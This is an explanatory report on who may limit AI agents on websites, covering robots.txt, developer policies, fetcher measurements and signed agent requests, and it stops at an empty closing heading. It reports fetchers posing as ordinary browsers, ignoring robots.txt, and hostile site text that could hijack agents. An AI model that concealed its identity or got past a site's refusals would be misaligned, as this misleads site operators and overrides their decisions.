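# Who should decide what AI agents may do on a given website

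## What happens when an AI agent visits a website, and who can limit it?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task for a person in several steps. Many of those steps now take place on other people's websites, where agents search shops, fill in forms, log in to accounts, book appointments and check out. Microsoft's web-analytics service, Clarity, shows site owners how often agents do each of these things (Naghdy, 2026, *Agents act, LLMs recommend, People browse*).

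Four parties can limit an AI agent's visit to a website. The user gives the agent its instructions. The agent developer builds the agent and usually runs the model behind it. The site operator runs the website and answers the agent's requests. Many sites also use a content delivery network (CDN), a company such as Cloudflare that carries traffic between the site and its visitors and can filter it. These parties do not always want the same thing. For example, a shop may want customers to see promotions and add-ons, while a customer may use an agent to avoid seeing them.

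### Buying a kettle, request by request

Suppose a user tells an agent to find an electric kettle for under $50 on a particular shop's site, log in to the user's account there and buy it.

The first limits apply before anything reaches the shop. The user's request sets some of them: one shop, one kettle, $50. The developer set others when it trained the model and wrote the software around it. That software may block certain sites or kinds of purchase, or pause to ask the user.

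Then the agent requests the shop's home page. A web request is a short message that contains the page's address, descriptive lines called headers, and the network address where the answer should go. If the shop uses a CDN, the message arrives there first. More than 20% of the web sits behind one CDN, Cloudflare, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*. The CDN checks the message against its own lists and the shop's settings, then passes it on, tests the visitor, or returns an error. The shop's server never receives a request that the CDN rejects, and the shop's owner may not have chosen the setting that blocked it. According to *Block AI Bots*, a Cloudflare guide for customers, domains that join Cloudflare from 15 September 2026 block agents by default on any page that displays ads.

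If the request gets through, the server returns the page, and the model reads it and produces the next action, such as typing "kettle" into the search box. That action sends more requests, and the CDN or the shop can refuse any of them. A shop can also hold an agent up without refusing anything, if the agent can't work out the full price from its pages. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) assessed 330 merchants with online stores and found that the full price of a purchase could be worked out from the published pages at only 18. An agent with a $50 spending limit may well find the kettle but have no way to check whether the full price is within that limit.

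The next step is logging in. The agent or the user enters the user's password, unless the browser already holds a cookie, a small token that the server issued at an earlier login and that the browser sends back with every request. The server then treats everything the agent does as the user's own action, although a correct password shows only that the sender has the password. The user can refuse to give the agent the password. The shop can ask for a code from the user's phone, which requires the user to take part, and the developer can build the agent so that it always gives the login page to the user.

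At checkout, the developer can require the agent to get the user's approval before placing the order, the shop can decline the order, and the card issuer can refuse the payment. Afterwards, the shop can still cancel the sale, close the account or go to court.

### Four kinds of automated visitor

The shop's control over this depends on what its server can detect about the visitor, which varies a good deal among automated visitors.

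A crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, goes through many pages on its owner's initiative to build a search index or collect training data. A user-triggered fetcher retrieves a page when somebody asks an AI assistant a question. Google's documentation makes a similar distinction between crawlers, which discover and scan sites automatically, and fetchers, which typically make a single request on a user's behalf. If the user had only asked what the kettle costs, a fetcher would have been enough, with no clicking or login.

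Buying the kettle requires a browser agent, which operates a real web browser as a person would. Some, such as Perplexity's Comet browser and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, run on the user's device. Their requests come from the user's home connection and carry the user's cookies, although the model that chooses what to click usually runs on the developer's machines. Others run entirely on the developer's servers, as Google says its Google-Agent does. Google publishes the range of network addresses that agent uses. The remote browser starts without the user's cookies, so somebody has to log in again, and the shop then receives a customer's password from a data center.

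| Visitor | What starts the visit | Where requests come from | Name in the request | Logged in as the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawler | The owner's own schedule | The owner's servers | Usually its own, e.g. GPTBot | No |
| User-triggered fetcher | A user's question | Usually the developer's servers | Often its own, e.g. ChatGPT-User, Claude-User | No |
| Browser agent on the user's device | A user's instruction | The user's own connection | Usually that of an ordinary browser | Often already |
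| Browser agent on the developer's servers | A user's instruction | A data center | Sometimes its own, e.g. Google-Agent | Only after a fresh login |

The name in the fourth column comes from the User-Agent header, the line of a request in which a program identifies itself. The header OpenAI publishes for GPTBot starts with "Mozilla/5.0", as an ordinary browser's does, and includes "GPTBot/1.3" later in the line. Google-Agent's desktop header is close to what Chrome on a Linux computer would send, with the agent's name added in the middle. Because the header is plain text, a programmer can delete the name in seconds, and an impostor can add it just as fast. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) relies partly on this header to identify who runs a bot, and lists the weakness of self-declared identity as a known limitation.

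Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, measured fetchers without relying on the User-Agent header. They put pages on their own websites, asked AI services questions about them, and put a different tag in the web address for each service, so the server's log showed which service had caused each request. OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers used their own names and typically sent one request per question. The fetcher of xAI, which makes the Grok assistant, presented itself as a browser on a Mac, so a site that sorted visitors by User-Agent would have counted its requests as visits from people. It typically sent six requests per question. Its requests came from more than a thousand networks, and of the 100 that the researchers checked by hand, only 38 came from hosting companies.

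Operators have some reason to hide that their agents are bots. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues also visited 555 merchant sites with two programs that openly identified themselves, a simple bot and an automated browser. At 105 of the sites, neither program could read even the home page. The share was 29% among retailers and 43% among the 35 travel sites. The sample consists of merchants that two payment processors name as clients, so it doesn't represent shops in general. Many of these barriers may be old bot filters that nobody set up with AI agents in mind, but they still block agents that identify themselves. Signed requests, which let a site verify who runs an agent, are meant to give operators some benefit for identifying their agents.

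Shops have the most reason to suspect agents at the login page, where criminals use programs to try out stolen passwords. PPC Land, a marketing news site, calls the behavior of agents that log in and buy for real shoppers "mechanically indistinguishable" from such attacks. Knowing an agent's developer only partly solves this problem. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for Google-Agent* distinguishes bots that their operator controls directly from bots that end users can control. With the second kind, a shop may know that a request comes from Google's servers but not whether the person directing the bot is a customer or a thief.

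### Four kinds of rule

A shop that does not want agents at its checkout can publish a rule saying so, for example in robots.txt, the text file in which a site lists what automated programs may fetch. Cloudflare (2025) calls the directives in such a file effectively a "keep out" sign, with no formal access control behind it. The rule works if the developer has programmed the agent to look for it and obey it. There is also dispute over whether robots.txt applies to an agent acting for a user.

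It can also write the ban into its terms of service, making it part of a contract that binds those who agreed to it. In the kettle case that is most plausibly the user, who opened the account, while the agent's developer may never have accepted the terms. If the agent buys the kettle anyway, the order goes through, and the shop can then only close the account or sue for breach of contract.

A technical block stops an agent's order whether or not the shop is entitled to refuse it, and without anyone's agreement, but only if the filter recognizes the agent. An agent that runs on the user's device and sends an ordinary browser's header is hard to recognize. Filters also mistake some people for agents and block them.

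Finally, legislatures and courts can impose legal prohibitions, which bind even people who never agreed to them. The main one in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the 1986 anti-hacking statute, which forbids accessing a computer without authorization. In the kettle example, whether the agent violates the CFAA depends on whose authorization counts, the customer's or the shop's. That question is unsettled. In August 2026 a federal appeals court vacated a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity over a shopping agent working inside customers' accounts. Laws can also forbid a site from refusing access.

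People often treat these four as the same thing, as when a company calls an agent that ignored its robots.txt a trespasser. Much of the litigation is about whether breaking one kind of rule amounts to breaking another.

### How much agent traffic there is

Published figures for agent traffic vary widely, mostly because people confuse "bots" with "agents". In June 2026, Cloudflare's public tracker showed bots making 57.6% of web requests. IBM's *The web's top user?* reported that figure but warned against reading too much into it. Weiss and colleagues, writing for Cloudflare, present passing the halfway mark as a milestone for "agent traffic", which is misleading because the count also includes search crawlers and password-guessing scripts.

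Few website visitors are AI agents acting for a person. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, classified 9.8 million visitors over 30 days ending in late November 2026 and found that 44% were bots and 0.2% were AI agents browsing for a person. His method detects only visitors that run a page's scripts, so it misses simple programs that only fetch the page, and his service has only a few dozen customers. However, he sells agent detection, so his commercial interest would favor a higher figure.

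A larger count supports this. Microsoft Clarity's *What AI Agents Did on Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026* (2026) covers 979 shopping sites, chosen from those with the most agent traffic. On the busiest day, 28 November, these sites had 497,870 agent sessions and about 546.4 million human sessions, or roughly one agent session for every 1,100 human ones.

AI agent traffic is growing fast, but from a small base. On Cloudflare's network, page fetches prompted by users' questions rose more than fifteenfold during 2025, according to the headline figure in the company's annual review, or more than 21-fold between January and early December, according to the review's text. Crawling for AI training, at its peak, was still 32 times as large. Fortune (2026) reported that HUMAN Security, a bot-detection company, measured a rise of 7,851% in a year, or about eightyfold, in traffic from agents that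 click links and fill in forms. Increases that large mostly reflect how little of this traffic there was the year before. Growth has continued, however, and DataDome, another detection company, saw AI agent traffic grow 41.5% in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*.

Most of these visits end without a purchase. Clarity recorded a purchase in 10,251 of about 5.1 million agent sessions between 18 and 30 November, or about one in 500, and a human may have taken over to finish some of those. An earlier Clarity analysis found checkout activity in 25.21% of agent sessions and 14.65% of human ones, but it covered other sites and fewer agents, and reaching a checkout falls well short of paying. Rijo (2026) examined these figures in *Checkout appears in 25% of AI agent sessions vs 15% for humans* and asked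 whether a site owner can tell if an agent or a human pressed the button. In HUMAN Security's October count, 85% of agent requests went to product and search pages. For now, then, a rule about reading affects nearly all agent traffic, while a rule about buying affects only the small part that involves money.

The mix of agents visiting websites changes fast. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that HUMAN Security attributed 48% of agent traffic to Comet in April 2026. By October, Comet's share had fallen to 3.6%, Meta's agent Muse sent 59% of requests, and Meta and OpenAI together sent 89%. Any limits these two developers build into their products therefore apply to about nine in ten agent requests, though website owners had no part in choosing those limits.

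### What "may do" covers

All four parties can already stop the kettle purchase at some point, and nobody disputes that the user may cancel it. The disagreement is about refusals by the others. One question is whether the shop's refusal of the agent binds a customer who has every right to shop there in person. Another is whether the developer may help that customer get past the refusal, for instance by having the agent identify itself as an ordinary browser. The general question is whose decision should prevail when the site operator, the agent developer and the user disagree about a particular action on a particular site.

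The answer may depend on the action. The user could read the kettle's page unaided, and an agent reading it adds some load to the shop's server and perhaps loses the shop an ad view. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also reuse pages, answering one person's question from a copy fetched for somebody else. After a page changes, the old version can persist in answers for half an hour to a day or more. The first user's right to look at the page does not obviously cover serving it to other people, possibly with an outdated price.

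When the agent logs in, it uses an account based on an agreement between the shop and one customer. When it buys something, money is involved and a dispute becomes possible. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out that in such a dispute, the only record of the terms shown at the time of the decision may be the agent's own. If the user likes the kettle and has the agent post a review, the review affects other shoppers, who gave no instruction and may not know that a program wrote it.

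## Does robots.txt apply to an agent acting for a user?

Robots.txt is the oldest rule a site operator can publish for automated visitors, and agent developers disagree about whether it covers a program that a user has sent. In 1994, when crawlers were overwhelming his website, Martijn Koster proposed that sites keep a text file in a fixed place listing what crawlers should not access. Search engines adopted the idea, and according to the slide deck *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, it served as an informal standard for more than 20 years. In 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal version, RFC 9309, by Koster and three Google employees.

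### How the file works

A robots.txt file consists of groups. A group opens with one or more User-agent lines, which name programs, and continues with Allow and Disallow rules, which name paths on the site. The shop that sells the kettle might publish this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ChatGPT-User
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /reviews/
Allow: /reviews/kettles
```

The path "/" matches every address on the site, so in the first group the site owner asks GPTBot (OpenAI's training crawler) and ChatGPT-User (its user-triggered fetcher) to fetch nothing. The asterisk stands for every program that the file doesn't name. When two rules match the same address, the longer one applies, so the kettle reviews stay open while all other reviews are closed.

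A program follows the group that names it and ignores the general one. If the shop later adds a group for Anthropic's Claude-User that closes only the careers page, Claude-User may read every review on the site, which the shop probably did not intend. If a server error prevents a crawler from fetching the file, the crawler must treat the whole site as closed, but if the server answers "not found" or "forbidden", the crawler may fetch anything. Under the standard, a firewall that refuses all of a crawler's requests, including the one for robots.txt, therefore lifts the file's restrictions. Anthropic similarly warns site owners that blocking its network addresses also keeps its bots from reading the file.

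Robots.txt cannot block a program from accessing a site. *RFC 9309* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues) describes rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and says they "are not a form of access authorization". It advises operators who need to control access to use something like a password, and warns that listing a path in robots.txt makes it public. United States courts have had to consider whether ignoring the file amounts to circumventing a technical protection, but it was plainly not designed as one.

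### What the developers promise

OpenAI treats its two programs in the sample file differently. Its crawlers respect robots.txt, and OpenAI tells advertisers that if a site disallows them, "crawling will stop immediately". For ChatGPT-User, OpenAI writes, "Because these actions are initiated by a user, robots.txt rules may not apply." That sentence is fairly new; according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*, the earlier documentation presented robots.txt as governing ChatGPT-User as well as the crawlers.

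Anthropic took the opposite approach to OpenAI. PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* dates OpenAI's edit to December 2025 and Anthropic's commitment to 25 February 2026, when Anthropic described its three bots separately and promised that all of them would honor robots.txt. Anthropic makes no exception for fetches that a user starts, so a site that disallows Claude-User stops Anthropic's system from retrieving its pages for a user's question. The promise covers these three bots, and Anthropic deals with Claude-Agent, its name for the browsers it hosts for Claude, in a separate document.

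Google's ordinary crawlers always respect robots.txt when they crawl automatically. Google says its user-triggered fetchers "generally ignore" the rules because a user requested the fetch. PPC Land's *Google Agent joins the crawler list* classifies Google-Agent, Google's remote browser agent, as one of these fetchers. Perplexity gives the same reason for exempting Perplexity-User, according to Search Engine Journal. xAI's documentation doesn't address this.

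If every developer does what it has published, the sample file produces these results:

| Program | An ordinary kettle page | The toaster reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | Stays away | Stays away |
| ChatGPT-User | May fetch it despite the rule | May fetch them despite the rule |
| Claude-User | Fetches it | Stays away |
| Google-Agent, Perplexity-User | Fetch it | Probably fetch them despite the rule |
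| xAI's fetcher | Fetches it | No published policy |

The shop may also be using the wrong robots.txt line for its purpose. Search Engine Journal points out that a third OpenAI program, OAI-SearchBot, determines whether a site appears in ChatGPT's search results. Disallowing ChatGPT-User therefore doesn't hide the shop from those results, and it doesn't reliably keep ChatGPT-User out either.

These differences make compliance figures hard to interpret. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI companies for access, counts any request for a disallowed address as a bypass, whatever the operator's policy, so OpenAI can find no violation in the same server log.

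### A browser or a crawler?

OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all treat a fetch made at a user's request as the user's own visit. RFC 9309, the robots.txt standard, doesn't settle whether they are right. It gives the browser as an example of a client that displays a web page. It defines crawlers as "automated clients" and gives the example of search engines, whose crawlers follow links from page to page. A user-triggered fetcher is automated, but it doesn't display the page and usually doesn't follow links through a site. Chen and colleagues note that the standard doesn't address fetches that users trigger. They think such a fetcher arguably falls under robots.txt, because it hands the page to software and not to a person.

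*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for the browser view. It proposes that an agent should have the same presumption of access as the human it represents, "no more, no less". An anonymous visitor's agent may read the kettle page because the visitor may, and a subscriber's agent may use the subscription. Nobody may copy a million pages for resale, with or without an agent. The history of robots.txt gives this view some support, since Koster wanted relief from programs that were overloading his site, and an agent opening one page for one person puts about the same load on a server as the person's own visit would.

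But that is true only of some fetchers. xAI's typically sends six requests per question, and when Chen and colleagues served it an endless chain of redirects, it made 57 to 77 requests before it stopped. They also used a standard header, Retry-After, to request a ten-second wait before the next attempt, but no service waited and then retried. They cite an earlier audit in which one question could set off 10 to 40 fetches, and few people would open 40 pages to answer one question.

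Reuse of fetched pages is a bigger problem for the browser view. Chen and colleagues asked eight consumer apps about a page from one login, then asked about the same page from a second login. ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's app answered the second user from the copy fetched for the first in every run, while Gemini's app never did. Bandara and colleagues themselves put "multi-user content aggregation" outside their principle, along with commercial training. By that test, ChatGPT is doing more than visiting a page for the first user when it stores the page and reuses it for others. On this point, Google's claim to an exemption from robots.txt looks better founded than OpenAI's, at least for pages not already in Google's index. For pages in the index, Google's API reads a stored copy. Anthropic also shares pages across users but doesn't claim the exemption.

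It also matters whether the user or the model chose the page. A user who pastes in a link and asks for a summary has requested that page, just as someone who clicks the link has. If the user asks for the best kettle under $50, the model might pick a dozen pages to read that the user never requested. The published exemptions don't make this distinction. OpenAI's covers any page that ChatGPT-User visits after a question. The argument for ignoring robots.txt is strong when the user chose the page, especially if nobody else gets the copy, and much weaker when the model chose it.

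The case for treating agents like browsers is strongest for browser agents that run on a user's own device. Robots.txt has almost no effect on them anyway, because they usually send no name of their own for a rule to match.

### What the fetchers did when somebody checked

Chen and colleagues ran their tests between 15 September and 10 November 2026, usually at least three times per condition. They used two of their own websites, one behind Cloudflare and one with no intermediary, and matched each page request to a service using the tagged addresses described earlier.

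Only Anthropic's fetcher, Claude-User, requested robots.txt. It did so within a second before requesting its first page, and 99.9% of its page requests came within an hour of a request for the file. It renewed its copy every 60 to 70 minutes, so a new rule can take about an hour to reach it. The researchers saw no request for the file from ChatGPT-User and none that they could trace to xAI. Of the ten consumer apps they also tested, one requested the file before the page, five apparently didn't (including ChatGPT), two gave unclear results, and two never fetched the page.

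The paper's abstract concludes from this that "OpenAI and xAI do not honor robots.txt", which is stronger than the evidence. Both test sites served a robots.txt that allowed every crawler on every path. For the tests on other people's sites, the researchers kept only sites whose files allowed all the fetchers. The appendices include no test with a Disallow line. So the study never tested whether a fetcher would obey a restriction, and "not honored" means that the researchers saw no request for the file.

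It is reasonable to infer that ChatGPT-User doesn't follow robots.txt, because it hasn't read the file, unless it consults a copy that another OpenAI crawler collected. OpenAI's own documentation also supports this inference. The evidence for xAI is weaker. Its fetcher looks like a browser and uses a new network address for almost every request, and the researchers could not add a tag to the URL of robots.txt itself, so they could not have recognized a request for the file from xAI.

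The study also doesn't show whether Anthropic's agent obeys robots.txt, since an agent can request the file and then ignore it. The evidence that it obeys is the company's promise and a remark by the programmer Willison (2025), who found in his own early experiments that Claude-User "appears to obey robots.txt". Repeating the study with a single Disallow line would settle most of this. Kim and colleagues varied the rules in a 2025 study, though mainly for crawlers. Chen and colleagues report that, in that study, scrapers complied less as the rules got stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file at all.

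### Cloudflare against Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare publicly accused Perplexity of crawling sites without identifying itself. Perplexity replied that the requests were made for users who had asked questions, so they were not crawling.

The two companies were partly arguing about different things. Perplexity addressed whether robots.txt applied to the requests, but Cloudflare also objected that Perplexity had concealed who was making them. A right to fetch a page for a user doesn't imply a right to conceal who is fetching it. Google and OpenAI claim much the same exemption from robots.txt while publishing the names and network addresses of their fetchers, so the exemption doesn't require anonymity. Bandara and colleagues want sites to stop blocking users' agents, but they take the Perplexity case as proof that "bad actors" will alter their identifiers, and they call for signed identification.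 In doing so, they accept Cloudflare's account of what happened, which Perplexity disputed.

A site operator can block a program by name if it openly refuses to follow robots.txt, but may never learn that a program ignored the file if it doesn't identify itself.

### Most sites have written no rule

All of this concerns sites that have asked AI programs to stay away, and most haven't. For *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) read the robots.txt files of 600 randomly chosen websites on 7 October 2026. The sites belonged to business software and financial technology companies backed by the startup investor Y Combinator. Of the 569 sites that gave a clear result, 467 (82%) named none of the 14 AI programs on the researchers' list.

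Eighteen sites blocked a training crawler, and only five blocked a user-triggered fetcher. ChatGPT-User was named in 93 robots.txt files, but only one used the name to block it from any of the pages checked, so sites seem to name a fetcher mostly to allow it. The study covered six typical paths, such as the home page and the pricing page, and no login or checkout pages.

Young software companies want to be found, so this sample probably understates how many sites object. The researchers also run a company that sells measurements of visibility in AI answers. In broader counts, most sites have no rules for AI crawlers. specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* reports such rules on 13% of 668,523 sites in September 2026. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, found rules for GPTBot on almost 21% of the 1,000 most popular sites in July 2025. Because a rule can allow a crawler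 as well as block it, the share of sites that refuse can be no higher than these figures and may be lower.

Under RFC 9309, a crawler may access anything that robots.txt doesn't disallow. That is a sensible default for crawlers, but the lack of a rule is little evidence of what a shop owner thinks of AI agents, because many owners have never considered them. Even an explicit rule may not come from the owner. *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point* (Manic, 2026) describes a Cloudflare feature that writes the file by default from three settings.

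### What the file cannot express

Suppose the shop is happy for agents to compare kettles, and to order them if the customer confirms each order. It cannot state that condition in robots.txt, where a rule contains only a program's name and a path. Viewing the order page and pressing the button on it may involve the same path, in which case the shop can only allow both or disallow both.

The standard also has no rule for how fast a program may request pages. Some crawlers, including Anthropic's, support an unofficial line called Crawl-delay, but others don't. A site can set rules by purpose only if a developer runs a separately named program for each purpose, as OpenAI does for training, search and users' questions. If a developer used one program for everything, the site could not refuse training without refusing the rest.

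The largest gap in robots.txt for AI agents involves user accounts. A shop can use the file to ask a program to stay out of everything under /account/, but it can't make an exception for an agent whose user owns the account and has agreed to the visit. Robots.txt has no way to specify customers because it was designed for programs that read public pages.

### Proposed successors

The IETF's working group on AI preferences, AIPREF, is drafting a shared vocabulary so that a site can state once the purposes for which AI companies may use its content. In a draft example given by datalicenses.pages.dev, a catalog of such projects, the server sends a page with the line "Content-Usage: train-ai=n", meaning no AI training. Sites could put a similar line in robots.txt. The work has been slow. According to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), the group was still discussing whether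 to define its categories by purpose or by technology, and how the preferences relate to existing laws and terms of use.

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* that it would honor a common no-training signal in robots.txt. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic also back the signal. OpenAI calls the effort voluntary and expects to implement it "in the coming months". Anthropic began recognizing the signal on the day of the announcement, though a rule that names its training crawler, ClaudeBot, takes priority over it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that sites relying on two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, will lose their opt-out at Microsoft on 1 March 2027 unless they switch.

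This signal hardly applies to agents. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* explains that it governs how companies use content, not whether their bots can fetch it, and an agent that buys a kettle isn't training a model. Google's version comes closest to covering agents, because Rijo reports that it will also cover grounding, which means looking up web pages to support an answer from Gemini. A site that refuses training at Google will therefore also refuse grounding, even if it doesn't mind grounding.

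Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose a file that does deal with actions. It is called agent-permissions.json, and it sits at a fixed address on the site, as robots.txt does. In their format, the kettle shop's rule about orders could look like this:

```
{
  "verb": "click_element",
  "selector": "#place-order",
  "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": {
    "human_in_the_loop": true,
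    "rate_limit": {
      "max_requests": 3,
      "window_seconds": 3600
    }
  }
}
```

The verb is the action the rule covers, here a click. The selector identifies the part of the page, here the button that places the order. An agent may click the button at most three times an hour, and only if a person confirms. The software that drives the agent's browser checks the rule before each click and blocks it if the rule forbids it, so the limit works even if the AI model has misunderstood the page.

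The file can also contain broader instructions in ordinary English, such as requiring an agent that opens an account to add "_bot" to its username. Applying these instructions depends on the model's judgment. A hostile site could also use them to hijack the agent, so Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat them as untrusted text. A site that prefers agents to use a programming interface can direct them to it in the file.

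Bandara and colleagues propose a third file, agents.txt, which would set different terms for different kinds of visit. An agent would state in its request whom it represents and why it is visiting. A personal agent might get free access at a limited rate, while a training crawler would need a license. They also want agents to sign their identity so that sites can tell who runs them, though a signature can't prove that a visit is really for "personal use".

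Both files are at an early stage. Marro and colleagues have built a Python library for agents and a tool that generates their file for site owners, and they write that the standard's impact "will depend on adoption". Agents.txt is still only a design.

Both would also be voluntary, as robots.txt and the AIPREF signals are. *aipref update*, a post about the working group's progress, says that preferences "have no means to force crawlers into compliance". Marro and colleagues argue that a voluntary file still helps sites sort visitors. If well-behaved agents follow it, a site can stop blocking agents in general and focus on those that break the rules. Developers then have a reason to comply, because their agents are blocked less often. Search engines have followed robots.txt on roughly these terms.

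That bargain works only if sites keep their side of it, and so far many don't. About a fifth of the merchants' sites that de Valois-Franklin and colleagues tested blocked even programs that openly identified themselves. Marro and colleagues concede that advertising-funded sites have little reason to offer the bargain, because even a well-behaved agent doesn't look at ads.

A shop could also use this more precise format to set unreasonable rules. For example, it could forbid agents from clicking the button that removes an unwanted warranty from the basket. An agent that had promised to obey the file would then be enforcing the shop's sales tactics against its own user.

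### The European opt-out

In most jurisdictions crawlers can ignore robots.txt without legal consequence, according to PPC Land's *Czech publishers get new robots.txt shield against AI scrapers*. The European Union has given some machine-readable refusals legal force. Its 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of content to produce information such as patterns and trends. Article 4 withdraws this permission if the rights holder has expressly opted out, and a machine-readable opt-out counts for online content. A company then needs a license or another exception to copy the work for mining. Research organizations have a separate exception that an opt-out doesn't remove.

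The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and respecting such reservations. Signatories to a voluntary code of practice under the Act also commit to following robots.txt, as RFC 9309 defines it, when they crawl the web for training data.

The directive doesn't prescribe a format for the reservation. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, tracks several formats, including TDMRep, which was designed with the EU rules in mind. It finds the overlap between them "patchy", since a site that uses one often lacks the others. A Disallow line for GPTBot is an awkward way to reserve rights because it addresses one company's program and is about fetching rather than rights. The new shared signal against training states the owner's objection more clearly.

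Whether the mining opt-out applies to an AI agent depends on what the agent copies and how long the copy lasts. An agent that summarizes a news article has to copy it first, and that may well count as mining. But EU law has a separate exception for temporary copies that form part of a technical process, and in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice applied it to the copies that a browser makes on a user's screen and in its cache. The operator of a fetcher that reads a page for one user and then discards it can argue that the exception covers that copy too. If so, the opt-out would not matter. It would be much harder to argue that a copy is temporary if a service keeps it for a day and uses it to answer other people.

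Article 4 gives the kettle shop little protection either way. Copyright covers its photographs and perhaps its product descriptions, but not the fact that a kettle costs $45 and is in stock. An agent that presses the order button copies nothing for analysis, so the shop can't use a copyright reservation to keep it out of the checkout.

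## How can a website tell which agent is visiting, and for whom?

If the kettle shop wants to let only some agents use its checkout, it has to tell them apart. It may also want to know which customer sent an agent and what that customer allowed it to do. Engineers have a workable way to identify agents whose developers cooperate, but they are much further from a standard way to show what the customer allowed.

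### Why names and addresses are not enough

Anyone can forge the name in the User-Agent header. Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google also explain in their draft standard, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), that an agent running on Chrome's engine may need to call itself Chrome in the header so that pages display properly, even if its developer would like to tell sites that it is an agent.

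Network addresses are harder to fake, because the server sends its answer to the address in the request. Google and OpenAI therefore publish the addresses their fetchers use. But many developers rent machines from cloud companies, and the addresses come with them. When a developer stops renting a machine, the next tenant may get its address, and any site with an old copy of the developer's list will mistake the new tenant for the developer. A developer can buy its own block of addresses, but that is expensive, and the addresses may have a bad reputation from a previous owner. A developer can also agree on a password with each site, which works for a few partners but not for millions of sites.

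None of these methods reveals a browser agent running on the user's own device. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers of public services and businesses, warns that such agents "may be indistinguishable from the customer".

### How an agent signs a request

Web Bot Auth is a draft standard under which developers sign their agents' requests. The developer generates a key pair, keeps the private key secret, and publishes the public key in a file, called the key directory, at a fixed address on its own domain. Software with the private key can compute a signature for any text, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but can't produce one. The developer doesn't need to contact a website before its agent visits.

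Suppose a company at agentco.example runs the agent that is looking for a kettle. Under Meunier and Major's draft, its request for the list of kettles could look like this:

```
GET /kettles HTTP/1.1
Host: kettleshop.example
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 (X11; Linux x86_64) ... Chrome/...
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agentco.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
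    created=1796083200; expires=1796083500;
    keyid="poqkLGiymh_W0uP6PZFw-dvez3QJT5SolqXBCW38r0U";
    tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:(the signature, a long string of characters):
```

| Part | Purpose |
|---|---|
| User-Agent | Still names Chrome, so the page displays properly |
| Signature-Agent | Gives the domain where the developer publishes its keys |
| The list in parentheses | States what the signature covers: the shop's host name, the method (GET), the path (/kettles) and the Signature-Agent entry |
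| created, expires | Times in seconds since the start of 1970, here midnight UTC on 1 December 2026 and five minutes later |
| keyid | A fingerprint of the public key, which picks out the right one if the directory contains several |
| tag | Marks this as a Web Bot Auth signature |
| Signature | The result of signing all of the above with the private key, apart from the User-Agent line |

The shop's server, or its CDN, then checks the request:

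1. It fetches the key directory from agentco.example, unless it already has a fresh copy.
2. It finds the key that matches the keyid.
3. It rebuilds the signed text from the request as it arrived. If somebody has changed "/kettles" to "/checkout" on the way, this text will differ from what the developer signed.
4. It uses the public key to check the signature against the rebuilt text, and checks that the signature has not expired.

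An impostor can name agentco.example in its requests, but it can't add a key to that company's directory. The server has to look for the key under the domain the request names. If it searched all the keys it had stored, an impostor could publish a key on its own domain, wait for the server to store it, and sign requests in agentco's name.

Sometimes the check can't be completed, for example because the developer's directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat such a request as unverified rather than invalid, and to let their existing bot filters handle it.

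The draft requires less than this sample shows. A signature has to cover only the site's host name and the Signature-Agent entry, so anyone who gets hold of one can reuse it for any page or form on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Even the sample's stricter signature doesn't protect the body of a request, which usually carries the contents of an order form. The developer can add a digest of the body to the signature, but the draft doesn't require it. Without one, a program that relays the request could change an order for one kettle to ten without invalidating the signature.

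A developer also can't cancel a stolen key immediately. It can remove the key from its directory, but sites will keep accepting the thief's requests until they refresh their copies of the directory. With the cache setting in the draft's example, that could take a day.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that somebody with a key from the named directory signed those parts of the request. If the directory is on OpenAI's domain, the shop can reasonably conclude that OpenAI's software sent the request. If the shop doesn't know who owns the domain, it can tell only whether earlier visitors used the same one. A developer with a bad reputation can start again with a new domain, and the protocol isn't designed to prevent this.

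The signature doesn't show who the user is, since the developer signs a thief's requests with the same key as a customer's. It also doesn't show whether the user set a $50 spending limit or whether the agent will keep to it. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) compares this to knowing who is knocking without knowing whether to open the door.

Most requests have no signature, and Meunier and Major write that a site can't tell from this whether the sender is a person, a program or a program trying to hide.

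### Describing the agent, and proving what the user allowed

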